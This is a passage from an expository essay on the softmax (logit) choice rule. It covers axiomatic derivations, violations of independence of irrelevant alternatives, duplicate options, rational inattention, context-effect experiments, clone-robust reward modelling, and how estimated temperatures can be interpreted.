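Pitis assumes that a menu with one option is worth that option's payoff, that the odds between two options depend only on the gap between their payoffs, that better options are more likely to be chosen, and that improving an option never makes the menu worse. The second and third assumptions give the softmax rule by Luce's argument. The new axiom, "Value IIA", requires an option's probability to depend only on how much value the menu would lose without it, through one function that is the same for all menus.

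Let f(p) be the value lost by removing an option that the agent picks with probability p. A menu of two options must be worth both u(1) + f(p(2)) and u(2) + f(p(1)), since either option may be the one to go. The softmax rule gives u(1) − u(2) = T log(p(1)/p(2)), so

f(p) − f(1 − p) = T log(p/(1 − p)).

One solution is f(p) = −T log(1 − p). Adding any function h with h(p) = h(1 − p) gives another, and it takes a third option to rule these out. A menu of three must have the same value whether we add the second option before the third or after it, which requires

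h(p/(1 − t)) + h(t) = h(t/(1 − p)) + h(p)

whenever p + t is less than 1. Pitis shows that h is continuous and goes to zero as p does. Suppose h has a positive maximum M at p₀. Put t = p₀ and p = p₀(1 − p₀). The left side is then 2M, so each term on the right must equal M, including h(p₀(1 − p₀)). Repeating the step gives smaller and smaller probabilities at which h still equals M, which contradicts the fact that h goes to zero. The same argument excludes a negative minimum, so h is zero everywhere.

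In the running example, A alone is worth 3. Adding B, which the agent then picks with probability 0.269, raises the value by −log 0.731 = 0.313. Adding C, which the agent picks with probability 0.035, raises it by another 0.036. Without any penalty or noise in the calculation, the total is 3.349, the log-sum-exp, and subtracting the average payoff of 2.635 leaves 0.714, the entropy.

#### How much Value IIA assumes

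The exponential form here comes mostly from Value IIA, as Pitis acknowledges. Given the other axioms, Value IIA is equivalent to assuming that the menu's value rises at the rate p(a) when the payoff of option a rises. It is also equivalent to assuming that the value is the highest achievable payoff minus a penalty summed over the options. Someone who doubts the entropy bonus has no reason to find either assumption more obvious than the bonus.

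The same choice probabilities are compatible with other menu values. If randomness is error, or if deliberation takes effort and the default is to choose each option with equal probability, a menu of n options, each worth 3, is worth 3 for any n. Removing an option then leaves the menu's value unchanged, although the option's probability, 1/n, depends on the menu's length. Value IIA rules out both accounts and implies that the menu is worth 3 + T log n.

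Pitis values the menu because an agent that makes its own selection can still change its mind, for example after learning something new, whereas an agent facing an imposed gamble cannot. This is a sensible reason to add a bonus for having options, but it is hard to see why the bonus should be exactly T times entropy. The value of being able to change one's mind depends on how much one may yet learn, which T does not measure. Pitis concedes that the axioms do not explain why choice is valuable in itself, and treats the bonus as a design decision. An agent that always takes the best option also satisfies Value IIA, apart from ties. The theorem excludes this agent only because the agent gives all inferior options probability zero, even when one is better than another.

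Luce wanted to describe how people choose, so an experiment in which people violate IIA counts against his theory, whereas Pitis recommends a way for a designed agent to choose, and human behaviour has no bearing on that.

### Why Shannon's entropy and not another penalty

Fudenberg and colleagues start from a penalty and ask what IIA implies about its shape. Their chooser picks the probabilities that maximise

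Σ [u(a)p(a) − c(p(a))],

where c is a convex cost, the same for every option and every menu. At the best distribution, u(a) − c′(p(a)) is equal for all options, as it was for the options in use under the quadratic penalty. In every menu, then,

c′(p(a)) − c′(p(b)) = u(a) − u(b).

IIA requires the ratio p(a)/p(b) to be the same in every menu too. So for any two probabilities p and r, c′(p) − c′(r) can depend only on their ratio, which means c′(p) must be T log p plus a constant. Then c(p) is T·p log p plus a term that has no effect because the probabilities add to one, and the total cost is −T times Shannon's entropy.

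Other costs give other rules, which satisfy a looser version of IIA in which the odds are constant only after some fixed rescaling of the probabilities. One example is the cost −log p, used by the game theorist John Harsanyi. With one option worth 1 and n options worth 0, the odds of choosing the good option over a given bad one are 1.62 for n = 1, 1.41 for n = 2 and 1.10 for n = 10, whereas the softmax rule at T = 1 keeps them at 2.72 for every n. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that people with limited attention might take less care over the odds between two options when they seldom pick either, as this cost implies. If people do behave this way, the first step of the argument that singles out Shannon's entropy is false for them.

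Polson and Zantedeschi (2025), in *Entropy-Regularized Inference*, derive the same penalty from three requirements on a rule for scoring forecasts. The score must depend only on the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. An honest forecast must have the highest expected score. A forecast made in stages, first the continent and then the country within it, must receive the same total score as a direct forecast of the country. Since the probabilities of the stages multiply and their scores must add, the score must be a logarithm of the probability.

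For example, suppose a forecaster gives three outcomes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the second happens. Her log score is log 0.3. If she forecasts in stages, she first gives 0.5 to "second or third" and then 0.6 to the second of those. Her total score is log 0.5 + log 0.6, which is also log 0.3. The Brier score, which adds up squared errors, gives 0.78 for the direct forecast and 0.50 + 0.32 = 0.82 for the staged one.

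Under the log score, the average gain from adapting a forecast to new information is a KL divergence. Polson and Zantedeschi subtract this gain from the forecaster's payoff as a measure of complexity, and maximising the difference gives a softmax rule tilted from a default q. The deliberation model leaves the default free, but here q must equal the average of the chooser's own probabilities over all the situations she faces. An option that is worse than some other option in every situation therefore gets a default probability of zero, and she never picks it.

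The argument is weakest where it moves from scoring forecasts to making choices. The three requirements are reasonable for judging a weather forecaster, and they do single out the logarithm. But a diner who picks soup is not forecasting anything, and the requirements give no reason to penalise her for complexity, or to do so at a constant rate T. Polson and Zantedeschi present their result as conditional on the requirements and do not argue that other penalties are invalid.

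### Other rules against IIA

The table gives the odds of one option over another, first without a third option and then with it. All rows except the last use the payoffs 3, 2 and 0.

| Rule | Third option absent | Third option present |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax, T = 1 | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| Probit, noise of standard deviation 1.28 | 2.44 | 2.46 |
| Sparsemax, T = 10 | 1.22 | 1.27 |
| ε-greedy, random pick 30% of the time | 5.67 | 8.00 |
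| Thompson sampling, Pitis's example | 3 | 2 |

Probit violates IIA by so little here that detecting the difference would take hundreds of thousands of choices. So normal noise can work well in practice even if the exponential form is correct, and vice versa.

When sparsemax gives both A and B positive probability, the difference between their probabilities is the payoff gap divided by T. At T = 10 this is 0.1 with or without C, so adding C changes their ratio. The violations become large when an option's probability is close to zero. Pitis tested the whole Tsallis family, which includes sparsemax, by fixing two options at payoffs of 1 and 0 and drawing the payoffs of the others at random 500 times. Only Shannon's entropy kept the odds between the two fixed options constant.

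The ε-greedy rule picks the best option except for a fixed share ε of the time, when it picks at random. The odds therefore depend on how long the list is and which option is best, but not on the size of the payoff gaps. Removing A from the list raises the odds of B over C from 1 to 5.67, because B becomes the best option and takes over A's share.

Thompson sampling is a method for learning which option is best while using the options. The chooser has a belief about each option's payoff, draws one guess at random from each belief, and takes the option with the highest guess. In Pitis's example, option a is equally likely to be worth 2 or 5, b is equally likely to be worth 0 or 4, and c is certainly worth 3. With only a and b available, a has the higher guess in three cases out of four. When c is added, a wins only the two cases where its guess is 5. Option b still wins when the guesses for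 a and b are 2 and 4, but c wins when they are 2 and 0, a case that a wins without c.

Thompson sampling is a random utility model in which the noise is the chooser's own uncertainty. If her beliefs about the options are independent Gumbel distributions with the same scale, it is exactly the softmax rule, and the second column would match the first. When the beliefs differ in shape, Thompson sampling can even favour the option with the lower mean. An option worth 3.1 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise has a mean of 2.79, but Thompson sampling chooses it 90% of the time over an option that is certainly worth 3.

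A chooser who is still learning can reasonably violate IIA. Thompson sampling picks each option with the probability that it is the best available, given what the chooser believes. Once c is added, a guess of 2 for option a can no longer be the highest, and the odds of a over b should reflect that.

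## Duplicate and similar options

A chooser with nothing left to learn can also have good reason to violate IIA if two of her options are effectively the same. The economist Gerard Debreu raised this objection in a 1960 review of Luce's book. Suppose a listener picks a Debussy quartet over a Beethoven symphony three times in five. The shop then adds a second recording of the same symphony, under a different conductor, and she likes the two recordings equally. Under IIA the odds become 3 to 2 to 2, so she would now pick the Debussy only three times in seven, and would choose Beethoven more often than Debussy even though her taste in composers hasn't changed.

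In the better-known version, described by Matějka and McKay (2015) in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, a traveller is indifferent between a bus and a train and takes each half the time. The company then adds a second bus of another colour, and she doesn't care about colour. Under IIA, she would take the train and each bus one third of the time. It would be more natural for her to keep taking the train half the time and split the other half between the buses.

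In the running example, options A, B and C have payoffs of 3, 2 and 0, and at T = 1 the chooser takes A with probability 0.705. A second copy of A has the same weight as the first, 20.09, so the partition function rises from 28.47 to 48.56 and the two copies together get 0.827. B falls from 0.260 to 0.152, though the copy offers nothing new. Ten copies of A together get 0.960. The log-sum-exp rises from 3.349 to 3.883 with the second copy, so if we use it to measure welfare, that copy adds 0.534, more than the 0.313 that B adds to a menu with only A on it.

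Lowering the temperature solves the problem only when one option is clearly best. If the bus and the train have equal value, the rule chooses the train with probability one third at every temperature.

### What counts as one option

Together, g copies of an option with utility u are chosen with the same probability as one option with utility u + T log g. The same formula applies to degenerate energy levels. It is correct for a molecule because two states with the same energy are physically distinct, and each is compatible with its own full set of bath states.

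When the rule models a chooser, whether duplicating an option should raise its total probability depends on the source of the randomness. If the noise is how a traveller feels about buses today, two buses that differ only in colour get the same draw, so the second bus doesn't make the traveller more likely to go by bus. If the randomness is a slip in carrying out the choice, doubling the option's weight can be right. For example, a vending machine with two cola buttons will probably sell more cola to people who aren't looking. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so whoever applies the rule must first decide what counts as one option.

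The axioms in the previous section implicitly determine how duplicates are treated. Sandomirskiy and colleagues point out that their main axiom, unlike IIA, does not restrict what happens when a menu gains a duplicate. But their axioms also make options with equal payoffs equally likely, so when payoffs are single numbers, a red bus, a blue bus and a train with the same payoff are still each chosen with probability one third.

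When options are continuous, we can't count them, so the rule gives a small interval of options a probability proportional to exp(u/T) times the interval's length. That length depends on how we measure the options. Suppose a driver has 60 km to go, can hold any speed from 30 to 60 km/h, and doesn't care which. If we measure her options by speed, the chance that she drives at less than 40 km/h is one third. If we measure them by journey time, which ranges from one to two hours, the chance is one half, because driving at less than 40 km/h means taking more than an hour and a half.

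Switching from kilometres to miles would not change these probabilities, because it shrinks every interval by the same factor. It does change the log-sum-exp by T log 1.609, about 0.48T, so the value of a continuous menu depends on the units. The probabilities change only when the new scale stretches some intervals more than others, as switching from speed to time does. Pitis calls the choice of scale an additional modelling input. Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, uses ordinary length in the action coordinates its designer chose. The KL form of the rule gives the same answer in every coordinate system, because a change of coordinates rescales p and the default density q by the same factor at each point, but someone still has to choose q.

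### Nests, mixtures and split defaults

McFadden's own repair, from 1978, was the nested logit model. The analyst sorts the options into groups, called nests, and gives each nest N its own temperature T_N, no higher than the overall T. Within a nest, the softmax rule applies at temperature T_N. The nest as a whole competes with the others as though it were one option worth

V_N = T_N log Σ exp(u(b)/T_N), summed over the options b in N,

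so the probability of choosing nest N is proportional to exp(V_N/T). If T_N equals T, the model is the ordinary softmax rule. As T_N falls to zero, V_N approaches the best payoff in the nest, and duplicates count once. The table puts two copies of A in one nest, leaves B and C on their own, and keeps T at 1.

| Temperature within the nest | Two copies of A together | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
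| 1 | 0.827 | 0.152 | 0.021 |
| 0.5 | 0.772 | 0.201 | 0.027 |
| 0.1 | 0.720 | 0.247 | 0.033 |
| near 0 | 0.705 | 0.260 | 0.035 |

In the noise formulation, the Gumbel errors of options in the same nest have a correlation of 1 − (T_N/T)². The four rows correspond to correlations of 0, 0.75, 0.99 and 1.

The nest's temperature sets both how far the group counts as one option and how carefully the chooser distinguishes between its members, and a value that suits one purpose may not suit the other. At T_N = 0.1, a bus that is better than the other by 0.1 is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen, while a train needs an advantage of 1 over the buses to get the same odds. This difference in sensitivity is plausible for two buses on one route but much less so for two novels by the same author. The analyst also has to choose the groups in advance, and options don't always fall into separate groups. An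 electric bicycle, for example, resembles a bicycle in one way and a moped in another.

A mixture of softmax rules can reduce the effect of duplicates without sorting the options into groups. Suppose half of the travellers think a bus is worth g more than the train, the other half think the reverse, and everyone has T = 1. With one bus, the population splits evenly whatever g is. With two buses, the train gets 0.333 if g = 0, 0.425 if g = 2 and 0.495 if g = 5. The train's share stays close to the natural answer of one half when most people have a firm preference, because an extra bus then gains few riders from those who prefer trains. But each traveller still counts the buses twice, so the mixture doesn't solve the problem for people who are undecided. Mixing temperatures alone doesn't help, since with equal payoffs the train gets one third at every temperature.

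The drawback of a mixture is that it rules out very few patterns of choice. Sandomirskiy and colleagues cite a proof that mixtures with unrestricted payoffs can approximate any random utility model, so the analyst needs enough data to estimate a distribution of tastes.

A third repair changes the default q. If q gives one third to each distinct option, and the two copies of A share their third, the KL form of the rule gives the pair a combined probability of 0.705. This repair works at any temperature and for any number of copies. The difficulty is that whoever sets q must recognise copies and decide how much of a share a near-copy deserves.

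### Paying to find out

Matějka and McKay derive the default instead of assuming it. Their chooser does not know what her options are worth, because the payoffs depend on the state of the world, about which she has only prior beliefs. She can learn anything she likes before choosing, but her net payoff falls by T for each unit by which her study reduces, on average, the entropy of her beliefs about the state. This average reduction is called mutual information, and it is roughly proportional to the number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions she would have to ask to learn as much. Economists call the theory rational inattention.

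Two findings that lead to the same choice are a waste of money, so we can identify each finding with the option it leads her to choose. Write g(s) for the prior probability of state s, p(a|s) for the probability of choosing a in that state, and q(a) for the average of p(a|s) over the prior. The mutual information is then the average over states of KL(p(·|s)‖q). For a given q, she faces in each state the earlier problem of payoff minus a KL penalty, and the solution is

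p(a|s) = q(a)exp(u(a,s)/T) / Σ q(b)exp(u(b,s)/T).

The remaining step is to choose the q that maximises Σ g(s)·T log Σ q(a)exp(u(a,s)/T), where the outer sum is over states and the inner one over options. The temperature T is the amount of payoff she gives up per unit of information, and q reflects how promising each option looked beforehand. If the options all look alike before she studies them, q is uniform and the ordinary softmax rule results. As T rises, her choices depend more on q and less on the true payoffs.

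If the decision maker knows that two options have the same payoff in every state, they have the same exponential weight, and only the sum of their q values affects the objective. Her probability of taking one or the other is therefore the same as it would be with a single copy, and how she divides it between them doesn't matter. She has to know beforehand that the two are equivalent, so two buses that might be equally fast still count as separate options.

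Another version of the bus example covers the in-between cases. The train is worth 1/2 for certain, and each bus is equally likely to be fast, and worth 1, or slow, and worth 0. If the two buses always have the same speed, the rationally inattentive traveller treats them as one option and takes a bus half the time. If their speeds are independent, at least one bus is fast three times in four, so a fully informed traveller would take a bus 75% of the time. At T = 0.4 the rationally inattentive traveller takes one 85% of the time, because comparing the buses with each other takes less information than finding out whether both are slow. At the same T, she never takes the train if the correlation between the speeds is below about −0.31, even though at that correlation both buses are slow, and the train is the best choice, 17% of the time.

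### How a new option can help an old one

Once the default depends on the menu, adding an option can make an existing one more popular. Matějka and McKay's example has two states and three options:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Third | Y | −Y |

Let T = 1, let state 1 have a probability of 0.7, and start with only the first two options. The first is worth 0.3 on average and the second 0.5. She could learn the state and take the first option when state 2 holds, but she would gain only 1/2, and only in the less likely state. By the formula in Matějka and McKay's *Supplementary material* (2014), learning is not worthwhile once the probability of state 1 exceeds 0.622, so she learns nothing and always takes the second option.

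Adding the third option with Y = 3 makes the state worth knowing, because that option earns 3 in state 1 and loses 3 in state 2. The best default becomes 0.303 for the first option, 0 for the second and 0.697 for the third. In state 1 she takes the third option 98% of the time. In state 2 she takes the first 96% of the time, because it is the best choice once she has learned that the third would lose 3. The first option's overall share rises from 0 to 30%.

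Random utility models cannot produce this. In these models, a new option either becomes the chooser's pick or leaves her pick unchanged, so it can never raise an existing option's share. This property is called regularity.

The results depend on using entropy to measure the cost of information. *Discrete choice and rational inattention* (Fosgerau and colleagues, 2020) defines a broader class of costs, called Bregman information, and shows that for any one prior these costs can yield the choice probabilities of any additive random utility model. Costly attention can therefore lead to probit or nested logit as well as softmax. Rational inattention can still violate regularity, because a new option brings new uncertain payoffs and so changes the prior, which the result holds fixed.

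In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2023) tested the theory in the laboratory. Subjects saw a screen of red and blue balls and chose among actions whose payoffs depended on how many were red. They had no time limit, so they could have counted the balls. The first experiment recreated the situation in which a new option makes information worth having, and the data strongly rejected regularity, as the theory predicts. In a second experiment, which varied the reward for a correct answer, 81% of subjects showed no significant violation of the conditions that any form of rational inattention must meet.

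The entropy cost did worse. According to the 2018 working paper, subjects responded less strongly to higher rewards than the entropy cost predicts. The entropy cost also implies that people behave identically in any two states with the same payoffs, yet subjects told 60 red balls from 50 more easily than 51 from 50. In the best-fitting models, some states were harder to tell apart than others, and the response to rewards was more flexible. The results are good evidence that attention is costly, but poor evidence that its cost rises at the constant rate that yields the softmax rule.

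### Similar and inferior options in experiments

People do treat similar options as partial substitutes. *A unifying Bayesian account of contextual effects in value-based choice* (2017) illustrates this with someone who is indifferent between a good, expensive car and a poor, cheap one. If she is also offered a second poor, cheap car, she becomes more likely to choose the good car than the original cheap one. Amos Tversky documented this similarity effect in the 1970s. It violates IIA, which requires the odds to stay even, but not regularity. According to *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025), Luce remarked at the time that regularity was the only such axiom the data had not yet violated.

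Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto found the attraction effect, in which adding an option that is plainly worse than one of the others, but not all of them, makes the option that beats it more popular. In the related compromise effect, people favour options in the middle of the range. *Study on the Compromise Effect Under the Influence of Normative Reference Group* (2022) asked 60 volunteers to imagine taking a classmate to dinner at one of several restaurants that differed in surroundings and price. When only A and B were available, 20% chose B. In a second group, which could also choose C, 53.3% chose B and 36.7% chose A, so the odds of B over A rose from 0.25 to 1.45. If IIA had held, the odds would have stayed at 0.25, and with 10% choosing C, 18% would have chosen B and 72% A.

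Judging by the percentages, each group probably had 30 people, so 6 chose B in one and 16 in the other. A gap that wide would rarely occur by chance, but the true effect could be much smaller. The participants also didn't have to pay for dinner.

The same effect does not always violate regularity. In an experiment by Tversky and Itamar Simonson, described in *Deviations of rational choice* (2020), people divided about evenly between a low-priced and a mid-priced camera. When a high-priced camera was also available, about half chose the mid-priced one and a quarter chose each of the others. The mid-priced camera's share barely changed, but its odds against the low-priced one doubled.

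*Multialternative Decision by Sampling* (2018) explains that the restaurant result is a problem for the softmax rule and for any other model that gives each option a single number and makes its probability rise with that number and fall as its rivals' numbers rise. Under such a model, if A is more popular than B on one menu, it is more popular on every menu that has both, so adjusting the payoffs or temperature cannot reproduce the result.

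Rational inattention does not explain the attraction effect either. In Matějka and McKay's model, a chooser never takes an option that she knows to be worse than another in every state, and adding such an option to the menu does not change her choices. Yet in *Gaze-dependent evidence accumulation predicts multi-alternative risky choice behaviour* (2022), a study of choices between gambles, participants took the inferior decoys in only about 2% of the relevant trials, and the decoys still shifted choices between the other two gambles. Under the softmax rule, adding an option that is chosen 2% of the time reduces the probability of each other option by 2% of its previous value, so the odds between them stay the same.

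How much this matters outside the laboratory is less clear. *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* lists findings of the attraction effect in perception, motor planning and slime mould, but also cites work that questions its robustness in consumer choice. *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making* (Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp, 2022) identifies pitfalls in a common measure for detecting such effects. *Probabilistic functionalism as a limiting condition for robustness* (2025) found that the effect's size depends on how well the manipulated feature predicts the outcome people care about.

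*How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* (2025) found the decoy effect in a large dataset of British wine purchases. Buyers favoured wines that were both better and cheaper than others on offer, and the bias was stronger the more of them a wine beat on both counts. It was far weaker among people who bought wine often. So the softmax rule may be a reasonable approximation for experienced buyers of familiar goods, and a worse one for people who judge value by comparing the options on the menu.

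### Paraphrases and reward models

Duplicates are easy to produce in text, since the same point can be worded in many ways. Pitis gives the example of a language model choosing among eleven responses with equal payoffs, of which ten are paraphrases of each other and one makes a different point. The softmax rule gives the paraphrases a combined probability of 91% and the distinct response 9%. For the distinct response to be as likely as the ten paraphrases combined, its payoff would have to be higher by T log 10, or about 2.3T. Putting the paraphrases in a nest with a temperature near zero gives each point a probability of about one half.

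The problem also arises when developers train a language model on human preferences. People choose between responses, and developers fit a reward model that scores each response so that the softmax rule, applied to the scores, predicts these choices. They then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows that because these methods assume IIA, they can favour responses that people like less.

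Suppose 60% of people always pick a response about dogs, 40% always pick one about cats, and everyone chooses evenly between responses on their favourite subject. When a query shows two responses about dogs and one about cats, each dog response gets 30% of the choices and the cat response gets 40%. A softmax reward model fitted to these choices gives the cat response the highest reward, although most people prefer dogs. If the query shows one of each, the dog response gets 60% of the choices and the model ranks the two correctly.

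The problem remains when people are shown only pairs. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard way of fitting rewards to pairwise choices is sensitive to near-duplicates when people's tastes differ. The fitted rewards rank responses by their average win rate against the other responses in the data, so the ranking depends on which responses are included. Suppose people prefer a romantic description of a city to an artistic one 60% of the time, the romantic one to one about food 65% of the time, and the artistic one to the food one 90% of the time. The artistic description wins 65% of its comparisons on average and the romantic one 62.5%. Adding a near-copy of the artistic description changes these averages to 60% and 61.7%, so the romantic one now ranks first.

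Procaccia and colleagues ran a test of this kind with descriptions of Paris. They used OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini to write the descriptions and to simulate three types of reader, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-copies changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art. They set up the case to show that the failure can happen, and say it doesn't indicate how common the failure is in practice.

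Their fix weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. If three responses sit at the corners (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1) of a unit square, their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third at (0.9,1) reduces the third's weight to 0.025 and gives the copy 0.395, for a combined weight of 0.420. The other two weights fall only to 0.340 and 0.240. Procaccia and colleagues prove that with these weights a sufficiently close copy barely changes the fitted rewards, if people's preferences vary smoothly across the space. In the Paris test, the weighted rewards for the three topics stayed roughly the same.

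The designer must still choose how to measure the distance between two responses and how far the space extends, much as someone modelling the driver must choose between speed and journey time. For Paris, Procaccia and colleagues used numerical embeddings of the text and a unit cube as the space. They report similar results for other spaces.

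## What an estimated temperature measures

The rewards that developers fit to people's choices have no natural scale. The softmax rule uses only the ratio u/T, so tuning both the reward scale and the temperature is redundant, as Pitis points out. For the same reason, a psychologist who fits the rule to an experiment can estimate u/T but not T alone.

### Dollars, cents and utilities

Suppose options A, B and C are worth $3, $2 and $0 to a shopper, who picks them with probabilities 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. An analyst who records the payoffs in dollars estimates T = 1, and one who records them in cents estimates T = 100. These estimates agree because T has the same units as the payoffs, so the first is $1 and the second is 100 cents.

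Temperatures in dollars can be compared between people, but the comparison is easy to misread. If Ann's temperature is $1 and Ben's is $2, Ben is more likely to pass up an extra dollar. He may be less careful than Ann, or he may be richer, so that a dollar matters less to him. Suppose we measure payoffs by how much each of them cares. Ben's temperature then equals Ann's if a dollar matters half as much to him, and is half of hers if it matters a quarter as much. Their choices between sums of money are the same in all these cases. To say that Ann is more rational than Ben, we would need a common scale for how much they care, which their choices don't provide.

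Expected utility theory fixes a person's utilities only up to multiplication by a positive number and addition of a constant. Someone who is indifferent between $40 for sure and an even chance of $100 or nothing could have utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1 for $0, $40 and $100, or 0, 50 and 100. Both sets rank every gamble in the same way, but a temperature of 0.1 with the first set gives the same choice probabilities as a temperature of 10 with the second.

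The ratio between one person's temperatures in two conditions is easier to interpret, because the unknown scale cancels if her payoffs are the same in both.

### What changes when only the temperature changes

Halving T while the payoffs stay fixed squares every odds ratio, and a physicist with a thermometer can check this directly.

Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2020), in *Axiomatic Tests for the Boltzmann Distribution*, derive the distribution from a few axioms about the choice probabilities for every menu at every temperature. Every option has a positive probability, and the odds between two options do not depend on the rest of the menu. The probabilities change continuously with temperature. If one option is likelier than another at some temperature, it is also likelier in the limit as the temperature approaches zero. In that limit, the choice between two options either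 becomes certain or gives each a probability of one half.

The last axiom connects different temperatures. If R(β) is the odds of a over b at inverse temperature β, the Gibbs distribution implies that R(β₁ + β₂) = R(β₁)R(β₂), and setting β₁ = β₂ gives the squaring rule. The axiom requires only that, for each pair of options, the difference between R(β₁ + β₂) and R(β₁)R(β₂) never exceeds some finite bound, however large.

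That turns out to be enough. Suppose a wins in the cold limit, so that R grows without bound as β rises. Consider the odds at β₁ + β₂ + β₃, where β₃ is very large. Splitting the sum in two different ways shows that these odds are within a fixed distance of R(β₁ + β₂)R(β₃) and also within a fixed distance of R(β₁)R(β₂)R(β₃). So the difference between R(β₁ + β₂) and R(β₁)R(β₂), multiplied by R(β₃), stays bounded however large R(β₃) becomes. This is possible only if the difference is zero. (If a loses in the cold limit, swap the two options, and if neither wins, the odds are even at every temperature.)

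An experimenter can test the exact law that the bound implies, but not the bound itself, because no finite set of observations can violate a bound of unspecified size.

A researcher cannot directly measure the temperature of a person's choices. She can give people less time, but she does not know whether halving the time doubles the temperature or multiplies it by ten. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues therefore also prove a version in which the temperature is an unknown increasing function of whatever the researcher controls. This version makes the weaker but still precise prediction that the log odds of every pair must change by the same factor from one condition to another.

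Suppose that under time pressure people choose A over B at odds of 2 to 1, and B over C at 3 to 1. With more time, the odds of A over B rise to 4 to 1. The log odds have doubled, so if only the temperature changed, the odds of B over C must rise to 9 to 1. If they rise only to 5 to 1, no single set of payoffs fits both conditions, whatever the temperatures. If they do rise to 9 to 1, the researcher can use the payoff gap between A and B as the unit. The temperature in each condition is then one divided by the log odds of A over B, or 1.44 with little time and 0.72 with more, and B's lead over C is 1.58 units. Another pair's gap would work equally well as the unit, and would multiply all three numbers by the same factor.

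An experiment with a single pair of options cannot test anything here, since some temperature will fit any change in the odds.

### Temperature as time to decide

In *Multinomial Logit Processes and Preference Discovery* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2022), the quantity that the researcher controls is the deadline. If the chooser has t seconds, her choice probabilities are

p(a) ∝ q(a)exp(u(a)/T(t)),

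where q is what she would do with no time to think. For food, this could depend on the price and the brand, which she sees at once, while the payoff u also depends on ingredients and origin, for which she has to read the label. If T(t) falls from infinity to zero as t grows, her choices move from q to the best option.

When q is uneven, the raw log odds no longer scale by a common factor as the deadline changes, because habit contributes the same amount at every deadline. The test must therefore use the change in the log odds from their value at zero seconds. If q favours B over A by 2 to 1 and A is chosen over B at even odds after three seconds, the evidence has moved the odds by a factor of 2 towards A, and the log of this factor is the quantity that has to scale. The key axiom is that more time never reverses the comparison between two such changes. If three seconds of thought move the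 odds further for one pair than for another, then so do ten seconds. This axiom concerns only the order of the changes, but when the options form a continuum it determines the payoffs up to scale and zero point.

The temperature T(t) need not fall as the deadline t gets longer. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that it falls if and only if mistakes become rarer with longer deadlines. They mention evidence that very long deadlines can lead to procrastination, distraction and fatigue, which would raise the temperature again.

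In one proposed mechanism, the chooser compares the option they have in mind with another, keeps the winner, and repeats this until time runs out. Each comparison follows the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which noisy evidence for one option over the other builds up until it reaches a threshold θ in either direction. The better option wins a comparison with probability 1/(1 + exp(−θ × gap)). This is the softmax rule for two options with T = 1/θ, so a chooser in a hurry, who settles for less evidence, has a higher temperature.

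Using estimates from a study of snack choices by Milosavljevic and colleagues, they set the threshold at 0.849 for a four-second deadline and 1.442 for twelve seconds, which gives temperatures of 1.18 and 0.69. Tripling the time therefore raises every odds ratio to the power 1.7. For eight snacks whose values are spaced one unit apart, the softmax rule gives the best one a probability of 57% at four seconds and 76% at twelve. When they simulated the mechanism 10,000 times for each deadline, the choice frequencies were indistinguishable from the softmax probabilities, even though the simulated choosers made only 18 comparisons on average in four seconds. The simulation shows that the mechanism could work fast enough, but it isn't evidence that people choosing among eight snacks follow it, because the thresholds came from choices between two.

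The mechanism offers a second way to measure temperature. One can estimate the threshold from choices and response times with two options, then check whether its inverse matches the temperature fitted to choices from larger menus. The temperature scale is still a convention, because the model sets the amount of noise in the evidence to one.

### Puzzles against the clock

Ortega and Stocker (2016), in *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, varied how long people had to decide in an experiment and fitted the rule with a default. Thirty people on Amazon's crowdwork site saw puzzles made of six patches of black and white circles arranged in a ring. They had to set the colours of three circles in the centre so that every patch matched the centre in at least one position. Each puzzle had eight possible answers, only one of which was correct.

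Each participant practised on four puzzles for 90 trials of ten seconds, then completed 285 test trials lasting 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds. Participants did not know in advance how long a trial would last, though a cue appeared one second before the end. The test also included a new fifth puzzle, which was the puzzle they had practised most often with black and white swapped.

For each participant, Ortega and Stocker estimated a set of payoffs for each puzzle, one inverse temperature for each duration, and a default estimated from the overall frequency of each answer. They fixed the inverse temperature for one reference duration to set the scale.

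The fitted probabilities differed from the observed ones by 0.035 bits of KL divergence on average, compared with 0.050 bits for a softmax rule without a default. With less time, people fell back on answers that were often right in other puzzles, and on the all-black and all-white answers, as the model with a default predicts. The inverse temperature β rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the time, so each doubling of the time added about the same amount.

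The result is stronger evidence for including a default than for the exponential form. For each participant, the model uses 44 adjustable parameters to describe 105 independent frequencies, while the softmax rule uses 37, so part of the better fit comes from the seven extra parameters. Ortega and Stocker did not compare the model with a simpler one in which people either solve the puzzle in time or answer from habit. In that simpler model, the relative odds of the wrong answers would be the same at every duration. The fitted payoffs are some evidence against this, because people avoided some wrong answers more strongly than others, particularly the answer to the most common puzzle when it was wrong.

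Participants earned $10 for finishing, and a correct answer counted the same on every puzzle. Yet on the unpractised puzzle the fitted payoffs were nearly equal across answers, because participants had not learned which answer was right. The utility Ortega and Stocker estimate therefore combines what people wanted with what they had learned to recognise, and temperature is the part of the fit that varied with the time limit.

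Raising the stakes should have the same effect as lowering the temperature, but participants in Dean and Neligh's experiment on costly attention responded less strongly than a constant temperature predicts. Their temperature may have risen, or the second $10 may have mattered less to them than the first. Experiments that raise the stakes in games have the same ambiguity. Varying how much people must remember while they choose would avoid it, provided that the extra load does not change how they value the payoffs. The common-factor test would show whether it does.

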